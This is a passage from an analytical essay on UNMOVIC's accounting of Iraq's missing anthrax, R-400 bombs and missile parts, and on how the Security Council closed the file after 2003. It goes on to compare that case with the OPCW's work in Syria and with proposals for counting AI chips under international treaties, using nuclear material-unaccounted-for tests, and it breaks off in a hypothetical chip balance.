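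Dividing the file also allowed UNMOVIC to accept parts of Iraq's account. It considered the programme's annual reports for 1988 and 1990 credible. The 1990 report supported Iraq's figure for that year's anthrax production and did not mention large-scale drying. UNMOVIC asked for the 1989 and 1991 reports, arguing that they should exist because Iraq had produced the one for 1990. That inference was fair for 1989 but weaker for 1991, because Iraq said it had stopped making biological agents by the end of 1990 and was removing the evidence by June 1991. The main dispute about anthrax concerned January 1991, so it fell in the year for which a report was less likely to exist.

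### How UNMOVIC arrived at 10,000 litres

Anthrax is a bacterium that forms durable spores. Inhaling the spores of some strains kills 90 per cent or more of untreated victims. Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres of liquid anthrax, 20 in 1989 and the rest in 1990 at Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant. It had made 170 litres by August 1990, so nearly all of the declared anthrax dates from the months after it invaded Kuwait.

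The inspectors' estimates were much higher, and UNMOVIC recorded how UNSCOM had reached two of them.

| Basis of the figure | Anthrax made (litres) |
|---|---|
| Iraq's declaration | 8,445 |
| UNSCOM, from missing growth media | 15,000–25,000 |
| UNSCOM, from the capacity of the equipment | 22,000–39,000 |
| UNMOVIC, adding 7,000 litres to the declaration | About 15,400 |

UNSCOM's figures were estimates of what Iraq could have made. UNMOVIC instead started from information, which it called credible but did not describe, that Iraq had held 7,000 litres more biological agent at the time of the Gulf War than it declared. It thought the extra agent was most likely all anthrax, for several reasons:

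- Iraq was turning aircraft fuel tanks into sprayers, which UNMOVIC believed were for anthrax. It planned 12, each holding over 2,000 litres, so it would have needed more than 24,000 litres to fill them. By its own account, it had only about 3,400 litres left after filling its bombs and warheads.
- UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax on two fermenters and a mobile tank at a vaccine plant at Al Daura, where Iraq said it had made only botulinum toxin.
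- The 1990 annual report indicated that the Al Daura plant made no anthrax that year, which pointed to early 1991. A senior scientist there said that the fermenters had run in the first half of January, but could not say what they were producing.
- Together, the fermenters at Al Daura and Al Hakam could have made about 7,000 litres of anthrax in those two weeks.

Iraq had imported about 43 tonnes of growth media. UNMOVIC could account for the total to within a few per cent, but it found potentially important gaps in two ingredients used for bacteria other than anthrax. Making 7,000 litres of anthrax would have taken only 140 kilograms of yeast extract, less than the 167 kilograms that Iraq reported lost or stolen.

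Adding the extra production to what Iraq said it had left gives roughly the amount that worried UNMOVIC:

3,400 + 7,000 = 10,400 litres

Iraq said it had kept all its bulk agent at Al Hakam during the war and destroyed it there in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC doubted this. Iraq had ordered its weapons plants to move dangerous materials out by 15 January, and it said it had moved fermenters and growth media from Al Hakam. Leaving the anthrax behind would have been odd, since a direct hit on the store might have contaminated places as far away as Baghdad. UNMOVIC also had information that Iraq had dispersed about 21,000 litres of agent to distant sites, about half of it anthrax.

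If so, Iraq would have had to bring the anthrax back to Al Hakam in the summer to destroy it there. By then UN inspectors had begun visiting weapons sites, and Iraqi staff were removing traces of the programme from the plant. UNMOVIC considered it highly probable that the declared destruction had not taken place. It stated a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had survived and might still exist.

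### Problems with the presumption

UNMOVIC had good reasons to doubt Iraq's story, but they show only that Iraq probably did not destroy the anthrax where and when it said. Iraq might have poured it away at the distant sites, or after the declared date. UNMOVIC allowed for later destruction when it asked Iraq to prove any that had taken place. UNSCOM had found live anthrax at the declared dumping site at Al Hakam. Unless that came from production waste, Iraq had poured away at least some of its stock there.

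The estimate of 7,000 litres was also less well supported than it looks. UNMOVIC noted that its information about extra agent closely matched what the fermenters could have produced. But the fermenter figure was a maximum, which Iraq could have reached only by running the available fermenters at full capacity. It shows that the extra production was possible, but it is not an independent measurement of how much Iraq made. The main support for the quantity was therefore the undisclosed information, which Iraq could not easily answer because it had not seen it.

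More work on the growth media would not have settled the question. The 140 kilograms of yeast extract were about a third of 1 per cent of the growth media Iraq had imported, and even a government with good records might not have been able to rule out a loss of that size. UNMOVIC acknowledged that pursuing the yeast extract further was "unwarranted" because the figures would not become more precise. Yet in the anthrax cluster it asked Iraq to explain the missing growth media and did not exclude the yeast extract.

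Unlike botulinum toxin, the anthrax might still have worked. UNMOVIC thought spores kept in liquid could survive for 15 years if Iraq stored them properly, and dried spores could last indefinitely. It had no evidence that Iraq had dried anthrax in bulk. In 1990 a foreign company had failed to get an export licence for the special dryer Iraq wanted. But by 1993 Iraq was drying large quantities of a closely related, harmless bacterium at Al Hakam and calling it an insecticide, so it had acquired the necessary skill.

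Iraq could also have made new anthrax. In 2003, two of its facilities together held more than two tonnes of yeast extract, enough for about 100,000 litres at the ratio UNMOVIC used. UNMOVIC saw nothing that would prevent Iraq from producing on at least its old scale. It had set aside the balance for wheat cover smut partly because Iraq could so easily grow more, and that reasoning partly applies to anthrax. But an existing stock of anthrax would be ready to use, whereas Iraq had needed several months to make its declared stock, and a similar delay would have given inspectors some chance of noticing new production.

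### Measuring the anthrax at the dumping site

In February 2003 Iraq suggested that technology could show how much anthrax it had poured away. According to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles*, Iraqi officials discussed the subject with UNMOVIC at a technical meeting in early March and said they would soon submit a proposed method. Blix told the Council only that it would use "advanced technology". Whatever the technique, a measurement based on spores left in the soil would have to work backwards:

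litres dumped = spores found ÷ (share of spores still detectable × spores per litre when dumped)

UNMOVIC's figure of about 10,000 litres was roughly three times Iraq's 3,400, so the method would have needed an error smaller than a factor of three to tell them apart. In an invented example, a spore count that implied 3,400 litres if 3 per cent of the spores were still detectable would imply 10,200 litres if only 1 per cent were. Scientists would have found it hard to choose confidently between those percentages after the spores had spent almost 12 years in the ground. Blix warned that even if the technology produced a quantity, the results would remain "open to interpretation".

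Even a precise result might not have helped Iraq much. A figure of 3,400 litres would have confirmed its account of the dumping but left the alleged extra 7,000 litres unexplained. A figure near 10,000 litres would have accounted for nearly all the anthrax that UNMOVIC feared was missing, but it would also have shown that Iraq had lied about its production. Inspectors would then have had reason to doubt its other production figures.

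### Three counts of missing bombs

Iraq designed the R-400 aerial bomb in 1990 for aircraft attacking from low altitude. Each bomb could hold 90 litres of agent. Iraq built most of them as chemical weapons. The biological version, the R-400A, had a protective epoxy lining and a black stripe. In 1992 Iraq declared that it had made 1,200 R-400s, and it raised the total to 1,550 after admitting its biological weapons programme in 1995.

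The UNSCOM report that Türk and van Walsum circulated itemized what Iraq said had happened to the R-400 bombs and what inspectors had found.

| Declared fate | Bombs | What UNSCOM found |
|---|---|---|
| Still intact after the war, with a sarin ingredient | 337 | All of them |
| Still intact after the war, empty | 58 | All of them |
| Wartime bombing, with a sarin ingredient | 160 | Remnants consistent with the number |
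| Secret destruction, with a sarin ingredient | 527 | Remnants consistent with the number, and documents |
| Secret destruction, with biological agents | 157 | Remnants of up to 60 |
| Melting down, empty | 308 | No evidence |

The rows add up to 1,547, close to the declared total. On these figures, at least 97 biological bombs and 308 empty ones were missing, or 405 in total. But UNSCOM wrote in its list of priority issues that it could not account for about 500, because Iraq had destroyed them so thoroughly. Four years later, UNMOVIC put the number at "at least 300 to 350" and attributed it to UNSCOM's work. Neither body explained the difference, although the lowest figure is close to the number of bombs that Iraq said it had melted. The lower number in UNMOVIC's list does not mean that anyone had found the missing bombs.

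UNSCOM tried to limit the uncertainty by counting a part that Iraq had not made. Each R-400 had an Iraqi body and a tail section, with a parachute to slow its fall, taken from an imported conventional bomb. If inspectors knew what had happened to all the tail sections, they could calculate the largest number of R-400s that Iraq could have built:

maximum R-400s = tail sections acquired − those still in stock or used for other purposes

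Iraq supplied information on the tail sections in 1998, and UNSCOM had only the field check left to do when Iraq stopped cooperating. The method was promising because it could have tested Iraq's total without relying on its production records. It would have helped less with the biological bombs, since both versions used the same tail. UNSCOM acknowledged that a reliable maximum would not show how many bombs held biological agents, or which agents.

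By 2003 the tail sections had become less useful. UNMOVIC thought Iraq probably had tails available from its stocks of conventional bombs and could easily make new bodies for them, so a maximum for 1990 would not have ruled out later production. In its list of actions for Iraq, UNMOVIC asked for production and inventory records, an explanation of the codes on the bombs, and evidence that the production line had stopped after September 1990, but did not mention the tails. Al-Saadi had already told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed the inventory listing the bombs' serial numbers and contents.

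UNMOVIC did not think the R-400 was a good biological weapon. It had thick walls and a small explosive charge, so it would have scattered much of the agent as large droplets rather than as particles fine enough to inhale. UNMOVIC kept the bombs on its list partly because any use of biological weapons could have a large political and psychological effect.

### Digging at Al Aziziyah

Iraq said it had destroyed all 157 filled biological bombs at the Al Aziziyah firing range in the summer of 1991. It estimated that 100 had held botulinum toxin and 50 anthrax, which leaves seven for aflatoxin. UNSCOM excavated the range in 1997 and identified three intact bombs and fragments of about 20 others, but stopped digging because unexploded munitions made the work dangerous.

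Iraq resumed the digging in February 2003 and, according to UNMOVIC, had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments by 3 March. If every base plate came from a different biological bomb, these finds would represent 102 bombs, about two-thirds of the declared number. Blix told the Council that the excavation could at best establish how many bombs Iraq had destroyed at the site. Inspectors would then have had to find out how many it had made.

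UNMOVIC was more pessimistic in its paper on the clusters and thought the excavation was unlikely to resolve the issue. Inspectors could not tell the base plate of a biological bomb from that of a chemical one. The plate might even have been identical to the one on the imported conventional bomb Iraq had used as its model, a particular problem at a firing range. Some fragments had a black stripe or traces of epoxy, both signs of a biological bomb. But Iraq said that 25 bombs intended for aflatoxin had neither, so an unmarked fragment did not prove that a bomb was chemical.

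There was also evidence that Iraq had not kept the two kinds of bomb apart, or stored all the biological ones where it said it had. UNSCOM had found a few bombs made for biological agents among the 337 that Iraq presented as chemical. Photographs showed others at the Al Walid airbase in October 1991, at least two months after Iraq said it had destroyed them all. Finding exactly 157 bombs at Al Aziziyah would still have left the ones at Al Walid unexplained.

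In early March, laboratory tests could not yet confirm what the newly recovered bombs had contained. Scientists later identified anthrax DNA in liquid from two of them. UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003), published that November, said that a laboratory working for UNMOVIC had found the strain identical to the one Iraq said it had put into R-400 bombs. The strain was also indistinguishable from the anthrax in samples that UNSCOM had taken from the Al Hakam dumping site in 1996.

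The test was useful because a different strain would have exposed a false declaration. The match supported Iraq's account of which anthrax it had used and suggested that the bombs and the dumped agent came from the same programme. UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq had destroyed some of its biological weapons and agents at the places it had named, but could not fully establish the quantities. Finding the right strain in two bombs did not show what had happened to the other 48 that Iraq said it had filled with anthrax, or to the thousands of litres of agent it said it had poured away.

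## How the open list was ended after 2003

The war began before UNMOVIC could complete its twelve tasks, but the questions behind them were still open at the Security Council. In a report of 30 May 2003, UNMOVIC concluded that neither its 731 inspections nor Iraq's declarations had shortened the list of unresolved issues. The Council took another seven and a half years to end the remaining weapons measures, and it never declared any of the issues resolved.

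### The position in May 2003

The United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) reported that UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or restarted its banned weapons programmes, and no significant quantities of old weapons. In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) said this could be because Iraq had destroyed the missing items or because it had hidden them effectively. He added that inspectors had made no significant finds of weapons for many years. Iraq had declared most of the weapons destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision, and their destruction was largely complete by 1994.

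Blix did not choose between the explanations. The long run without finds gives some support to the first, because inspectors would have had many chances to find a large stock that Iraq had to guard and move for a decade. It is much weaker evidence against a small or well-buried stock. Inspectors had also visited Al Hakam from 1991 onwards without establishing that it was a biological weapons plant.

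Interviewing witnesses might have helped more than further searches. The Arms Control Association reports that inspectors held 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested with Iraqi scientists. Iraq had named people who took part in destroying the anthrax, but the inspectors left before they could question those people.

Even the newest account in the file did not balance. UNMOVIC put Iraq's imports of engines of the type used in the Al Samoud 2 missile at 380. Inspectors had apparently supervised the destruction of five, and 326 were still waiting:

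380 − 5 − 326 = 49

Iraq might have used the other 49 engines in flight tests or already installed them in missiles, but the Arms Control Association noted that UNMOVIC had not explained the difference. Iraq had imported these engines only a few years earlier, and inspectors had been in the factories that used them. Even under those conditions, 13 per cent of the engines were unaccounted for, which makes the gaps left from the 1980s look less surprising.

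The sanctions had ended by the time UNMOVIC reported. In April, Blix had told the Council that, under resolutions still in force, it needed assessments from UNMOVIC and the IAEA before it changed the sanctions. On 22 May, in resolution 1483, the Council ended the ban on civilian trade with Iraq without waiting for those assessments. It reaffirmed that Iraq must meet its disarmament obligations and said that it would revisit the inspectors' mandates. Iraq received the relief promised in paragraph 22 of resolution 687 without meeting the conditions for it. The Council had little reason to keep punishing the country for the conduct of a government that no longer existed, but its decision removed the main practical consequence of leaving the account open.

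### A list without access

The United States and its allies searched for weapons with their own units, which became the Iraq Survey Group. In April Blix suggested that UN inspectors could verify the results within a limited time. Ari Fleischer, the White House press secretary, said the same day that the coalition had taken on responsibility for dismantling Iraq's weapons. The coalition did not ask UNMOVIC for information or help. When the Iraq Survey Group sent an interim report to the US Congress that autumn, UNMOVIC received only the public statement about it. UNMOVIC wrote that it could not properly assess the findings without the evidence behind them.

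UNMOVIC kept working from New York. It compared new commercial satellite images with prewar ones and visited governments that had supplied intelligence. It also closely reviewed inspection reports, and reached some of its conclusions about Iraq's missile programme only through this later analysis. At the end of 2003 it had 51 weapons experts and other professional staff, with about 350 trained inspectors from 55 countries on call. It issued 16 more quarterly reports by mid-2007.

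This work could help UNMOVIC understand the old programmes, but it could do little to close a cluster of issues. The genetic tests on Iraq's anthrax were useful because UNMOVIC already had the samples. Most other questions depended on documents or witnesses in Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group could reach both, but it answered to the governments that had gone to war over the weapons, and no independent body could check its work for the Council.

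### What emerged about six gaps

The Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991 and had not rebuilt them, although Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to resume production once sanctions ended. The evidence on individual gaps in Iraq's account varies considerably. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) reviews much of it.

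| Gap before the war | What emerged later | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 conventional warheads | No Scuds; unreconciled records of imported and Iraqi-made warheads | Destruction without proof, and perhaps some miscounting |
| Over 500 tonnes of propellant | No hidden missiles for it to fuel | Destruction without proof, though the evidence is indirect |
| 550 mustard shells | Contradictory statements by former officials | Unsettled |
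| 6,526 aerial bombs | No stockpile of chemical bombs | Use in the war with Iran, or an error in the total |
| About 10,000 litres of anthrax | Scientists' statements about dumping anthrax at an undeclared site in 1991 | Destruction that Iraq had misreported |
| 157 filled R-400 bombs | Remains of 128 | Destruction as declared, for most of them |

Before the war, UNMOVIC presumed that Iraq still had a large stock of anthrax because it did not believe Iraq's account of destroying it. In 2004, Iraqi scientists told the Iraq Survey Group that they had destroyed anthrax in 1991 near a presidential palace at Radwaniyah in Baghdad, at a site Iraq had never declared. According to the group, the scientists had kept quiet because they feared how Saddam Hussein would react if he learned that they had dumped it so close to his palace.

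UNMOVIC had therefore been right to doubt the declaration but wrong about why it was false. The destruction had taken place, but Iraq had given a false account of it. Inspectors could hardly have guessed the scientists' motive, and more interviews might not have revealed it while Saddam was in power. By 2006 UNMOVIC thought it possible that Iraq had produced more agent than it declared, but concluded that all the bulk agent appeared to have been destroyed in 1991.

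That conclusion depends partly on statements by scientists who had misled inspectors before, and UNMOVIC still could not say how much anthrax Iraq had made. The glossary of UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) lists Radwaniyah only as a "suspected dumpsite".

The biological bombs left a smaller doubt. Iraq's digging at Al Aziziyah in 2003 accounted for 104 of them, and UNSCOM had earlier verified 24:

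157 − (104 + 24) = 29

Iraq said that the other 29 were at the same firing range, in a similar state. UNMOVIC judged from its samples that any agent in them would no longer work, even if the bombs were intact. This count covers only the filled bombs, not the 300 or so empty ones that Iraq said it had melted down.

The inspectors had caused some of the confusion about these bombs. In 1991 UN chemical weapons teams supervised the destruction of dozens of empty R-400s without realising that Iraq had built them for biological agents. UNMOVIC later acknowledged that inspectors had counted the bombs by type but had not photographed each one or noted its markings. When the markings turned out to matter, the destruction had already removed evidence, and inspectors had to ask Iraq for its own video recordings.

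### The chemical weapons that did turn up

UNMOVIC's 2006 summary contains a rough balance for the filled chemical munitions that Iraq said it still had in January 1991. It breaks down as follows:

28,500 = 22,000 destroyed under supervision + 5,500 bombed in the war + 500 destroyed in secret + 500 lost

The balance adds up, but its starting point depends on Iraq's figure for wartime use, which the Air Force document had put in doubt. UNMOVIC reasoned instead that Iraq appeared to have declared the vast majority of what remained, because UN inspectors, the Iraq Survey Group and coalition forces had found no stockpile. This argument is fairly persuasive for the 6,526 missing bombs, since thousands of large aerial bombs would be difficult to hide from an occupying army for years.

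One former official suggested to the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had kept about 500 of the 550 mustard shells, while others insisted that it had destroyed them. UNMOVIC described what remained unresolved as "a residue of uncertainty".

UNMOVIC's *A summary of Iraq's chemical and biological munitions* inferred from the inspectors' own small finds that more old weapons might surface. According to the United Nations, the United States told the Security Council in June 2007 that its forces were still finding residual material. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011. Iraq had made all of them before 1991. Many were corroded and some were empty, but many still contained potent mustard or traces of sarin, and these injured soldiers who did not know what they were handling.

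Those finds amount to about 4 per cent of the 130,000 munitions that Iraq filled. UNMOVIC had already explained how so many could be lost. Front-line units received chemical and conventional weapons together and often moved in a hurry, so they could easily mix up shells that looked alike. The finds were not a hidden arsenal, since an army that wanted to use its chemical weapons would need to know where they were. But they were still dangerous, which is a reason not to dismiss a gap in an account just because nobody meant to create it.

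### Retained, lost or destroyed without proof

Before the war, governments tended to assume that Iraq had either kept the missing weapons or destroyed them without proof. The later evidence mostly supports destruction, especially for the anthrax and the filled R-400s. Iraq had also often lost weapons, at least chemical munitions. Among the six gaps, there is direct testimony that Iraq deliberately kept the items only for the mustard shells, and other witnesses contradicted it. If Iraq's totals were wrong, some of the missing items never existed.

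Suspicion about Iraq's account was sometimes justified, and pursuing it produced results, so gaps in an account should not be presumed harmless. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk while UNSCOM was investigating a discrepancy in its imports of growth media. In 1997 inspectors identified 325 pieces of production equipment, 125 analytical instruments and 275 tonnes of ingredients that Iraq had retained from its chemical weapons programme.

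Most of the six gaps go back to the same secret destruction, so Iraq is closer to one test of how to read missing evidence than to six. Another government with similar gaps might have kept its weapons.

The Council could not have used most of this evidence in March 2003 either, because it came from an occupation that removed the government, captured its officials and gave searchers access to the whole country. Even then, some questions stayed open. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) notes that the Iraq Survey Group also found that Iraq had not adequately accounted for its VX. War and looting may have destroyed some evidence, and former officials still had reasons to protect themselves. But if searchers with that much access could not settle the questions about VX and the mustard shells, inspectors working under Saddam Hussein had little chance of doing so.

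### UNMOVIC's second thoughts

UNMOVIC was more sceptical about complete accounting in the lessons it published in 2007 than in its reports to the Council. With hindsight, it thought that much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 was accurate, with a few exceptions such as the undeclared dumping site. After Iraq's earlier lies, inspectors understandably wanted more precision than its reconstructed figures gave them, but those figures were often the best Iraq could offer.

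UNMOVIC now called proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". This is hard to reconcile with the burden of proof it had applied to Iraq. As late as June 2003, Blix told the Council that Iraq had to present the missing items or convince inspectors that they did not exist. The two positions are compatible if the inspected country must disclose what it knows and open its sites and records, but does not have to prove that nothing remains. UNMOVIC did not propose such a rule.

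It suggested that resolution 687 might have deterred the secret destruction by threatening specific penalties for it. That is doubtful, because Iraq destroyed the weapons partly to conceal how much it had left out of its declarations, and it was already under severe sanctions. A further penalty might have discouraged the destruction, but it would also have given Iraq another reason not to admit to it afterwards. The inspectors' advice about their own work was more practical. Where it was safe, they could have put weapons in sealed storage, recorded every identifying mark and destroyed them later.

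UNMOVIC found that better records would not have removed all doubt about Iraq's biological weapons. A single vial of bacteria can produce a large quantity of agent, so the smallest entry in the account may matter as much as the largest. Iraq said it had used 13 of the 103 vials of reference strains it imported. UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to trace everything Iraq might have grown from opened vials, because copies could have gone to laboratories all over the country. It thought monitoring was the best way to deal with this doubt, since inspectors could still watch for new production.

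Records outside Iraq were a stronger basis for accounting because Iraq could not destroy them, as it could its own copies of the contracts. More than 200 foreign suppliers had provided important equipment or materials for the missile, chemical and biological programmes, and about 80 branches of foreign banks had handled the payments. However, UNMOVIC found that private companies often withheld information.

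Experience with missiles also supported the Amorim panel's case for monitoring. UNSCOM had limited the diameter of liquid-fuelled missiles to 600 millimetres, because a wider body can hold more fuel and fly further. Iraq never formally accepted this limit but produced no missiles that exceeded it while inspectors were present. After they left in 1998, it developed the Al Samoud 2, which was 760 millimetres wide. Sanctions may have contributed to Iraq's earlier restraint, as UNMOVIC acknowledged about biological weapons, but they continued after the inspectors left and did not prevent the new missile.

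### Two resolutions and no verdict

On 29 June 2007 the Security Council adopted resolution 1762 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining. It immediately ended UNMOVIC's mandate and the IAEA's special mandate in Iraq. The American and British foreign ministers had assured the Council that they had taken all appropriate steps to deal with Iraq's "known" weapons. That wording did not cover the items on UNMOVIC's list, which were there because their fate was unknown. The United States told members that the Iraq Survey Group had shown that there was no significant stockpile. Russia objected that the resolution gave no clear answer about Iraq's weapons.

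The Council had good evidence that Iraq had no hidden arsenal, but it had not asked an independent body to confirm this or to work through the clusters of unresolved issues. It closed the inspectorate without deciding what the inspectors' open questions now meant.

UNMOVIC had published its compendium two days before the vote. It told the UN Security Council that it had first removed sensitive material. Its office closed on 29 February 2008, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10* (2008). The Council required the UN to keep strict control of information about how to make weapons and anything governments had provided in confidence. A UNMOVIC spokesman said most of the commission's documents were "sprinkled in some way" with such information, according to the Arms Control Association. The clusters were public, but these restrictions would make it difficult for outsiders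 to review the evidence behind them.

On 15 December 2010, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1957, which ended the weapons restrictions imposed by paragraphs 8 to 13 of resolution 687. Completing the actions in those paragraphs had once been the condition for lifting the ban on Iraqi exports. The Council welcomed the new government's commitments to disarmament treaties, including its membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention since 2009, but did not find that Iraq had "completed all actions" or mark any of UNMOVIC's issues as resolved.

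In effect, the Council stopped asking what had happened to the old weapons and asked whether it could trust the new government under ordinary treaty inspections. This was sensible for a country whose rulers had changed, but it would have been much harder to apply to Saddam Hussein's government, which had already broken its treaty commitments. It also set no precedent for how much missing evidence the Council would accept from a government still in power.

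### The list for Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, uses a similar method in Syria. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons. Since 2014, OPCW experts have compared that declaration with samples, documents and interviews, opening an "outstanding issue" wherever they find a gap or contradiction. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 issues they had opened were still unresolved, and some of these concerned potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. The new authorities promised to cooperate, and in 2025 OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites and collecting documents. The OPCW thought there might be more than 100 such sites, several times as many as Assad's government had declared. Its inspectors can now take their own list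 to the sites and witnesses after a change of government, which UNMOVIC never had the chance to do. This may make the list longer at first, since a more honest declaration will probably reveal items nobody had known were missing.

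## Setting a closing point for a count of AI chips

The Security Council argued about how much missing evidence it could accept from Iraq only after most of the evidence was gone. Governments that wanted to limit AI by counting chips could agree on how large a gap they would accept before they started counting. No such agreement exists yet. Researchers published several detailed proposals in 2025 and 2026, but these cover declarations and inspections much more fully than when an incomplete count would be good enough.

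The relevant chips are AI accelerators, specialised processors that do the calculations needed to train and run AI models. Developers train the most capable models on many thousands of them for months. Chips are easier to count than the software and training data a developer also needs, because large numbers of chips fill buildings and use a lot of electricity. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends treating advanced chips much as governments treat enriched uranium.

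### What the balance would contain

A country's chip balance would have the same form as Iraq's missile balance:

made + imported = installed + stored + exported + scrapped + unaccounted for

The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give each country 120 days to register every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is a chip from the US company Nvidia, and researchers often measure other chips in "H100-equivalents". The register would list the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where available, and countries would update it every 90 days. Inspectors would follow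 each new chip from fabrication to installation, and countries would give 14 days' notice before moving any.

Under the draft, a broken chip would still count as working until officials certified its destruction. An owner who threw chips away without a witness would have the same problem as Iraq, which destroyed weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and later could not fully prove what it had destroyed.

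Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), estimate that governments could set up a register of this kind in less than a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), propose also collecting production volumes and sales records from chipmakers. Inspectors could check a country's declared total against those records, a kind of check they often could not make in Iraq.

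### Where chips would drop out of the records

Even an honest country's chip count would probably have gaps, because owners would scrap some chips without documenting it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years. A country that kept 2 million chips in service would retire roughly 330,000 to 670,000 a year. If owners failed to document 1 per cent of these, 3,300 to 6,700 chips a year would be unaccounted for.

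Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, but acknowledges that existing chips would be a challenge. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records. They expect it to find the great majority of chips, since a fairly small number of large companies own them. They doubt it could ever be complete, partly because a government might press companies to falsify their records.

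Public estimates give a rough starting point for a count. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing power of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By July, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) used an Epoch AI total of 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. About 1.1 million more were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

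Some of that million may be an error in the total. Epoch AI does not have sales figures for every chip, so it infers many sales from company revenue and estimated prices. A 5 per cent error in 20.2 million would be about a million chips. Epoch AI also counts only five large chip designers, and its figures begin between 2022 and 2024, depending on the company. An inspectorate with access to the companies' books could produce a much more accurate count.

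Smuggling is the most worrying source of doubt because somebody is hiding the chips on purpose. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, despite US export controls, with a median of about 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS extrapolated from known cases with a statistical model. Epoch AI instead added up allegations of diverted or missing chips and reached a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China had legally imported or made. It warns that the true total could be higher or lower. A smuggled chip would make two countries' accounts wrong, since it would be missing from one's balance and the other's declaration.

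### Tolerances in the proposals

None of these proposals sets a number of missing chips below which an account would close. Scher and colleagues come closest to rejecting such a threshold, arguing that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a small percentage of a large stock could still be too many. They do exempt groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents from registration, but the limit applies to each group, so a thousand exempt groups could contain up to 16,000 H100-equivalents. The draft forbids owners from combining exempt groups to evade the rules.

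Other proposals describe a tolerance in words. Baker's earlier paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), would have inspectors verify that "not many" advanced chips were at undeclared locations. Aarne and Petrie think governments could reduce the unexplained amount until it was comparable to other marginal sources of computing power, such as the chips in gaming computers. This standard is sensible because there is little point in hunting for the last few thousand chips if a cheat could get as much computing power by buying consumer chips. But inspectors would have to estimate how many consumer chips somebody could realistically buy and connect, and that estimate would be open to dispute.

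Baker and colleagues mention that an inspectorate might consider 90 per cent confidence sufficient. A usable rule would also need a quantity, such as 90 per cent confidence that a country has hidden fewer than 10,000 chips. They limit their analysis to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which suggests a rough scale for that quantity.

Under one proposed sequence for AI chips, inspectors who find ambiguous evidence could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious area, demand more intrusive checks, ask the country to switch off some of its chips, and finally seek a partial penalty. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC had no agreed sequence of steps between asking another question and reporting that Iraq had failed to comply. But the proposed sequence has no rule for when inspectors should stop asking.

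Someone would also have to decide that the count is complete. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China must reach consensus before it acts. If the council had to declare the count complete, either country could keep the other's account open indefinitely, much as a permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked the suspension of Iraq's sanctions. Koopmanschap and Barten leave others to decide what should trigger a response to a violation.

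### The numerical test in nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors have a way of putting a number on this problem. Plants that process plutonium or uranium as powder or liquid can never measure it perfectly, so their books rarely match their stocks exactly. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

The IAEA reports this figure with its limits of accuracy, because a difference of 2 kilograms means little if the measurements could be wrong by 5 kilograms.

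Setting a closing point also requires knowing how much missing material would be dangerous. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The figures allow for material lost in manufacturing.

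The two ideas combine into a test of whether an account is accurate enough to be useful. Let σ be the standard error of the MUF figure, a measure of its typical random error. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever MUF exceeds 1.65σ, they will wrongly accuse an honest plant about 5 per cent of the time. To catch the loss of one significant quantity 95 per cent of the time, they need that quantity to be another 1.65σ above the alarm level:

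significant quantity ≥ 3.3σ

For plutonium, σ can therefore be no more than about 2.4 kilograms. A hypothetical plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year with a standard error of 1 per cent would have a σ of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so an annual balance could not reveal the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors would also need other measures, such as seals and cameras.

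A plant operator who understands the test can try to hide a theft within its margin of error, which the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF". An operator might also take many small amounts that add up to a significant quantity, which the agency calls "protracted diversion".

### A hypothetical balance of 2 million chips

A hypothetical country declares 2,000,000 chips. Inspectors see 1,960,000 of them, and certificates show that owners scrapped another 25,000:

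2,000,000 − 1,960,000 − 25,000 = 15,000 unaccounted for

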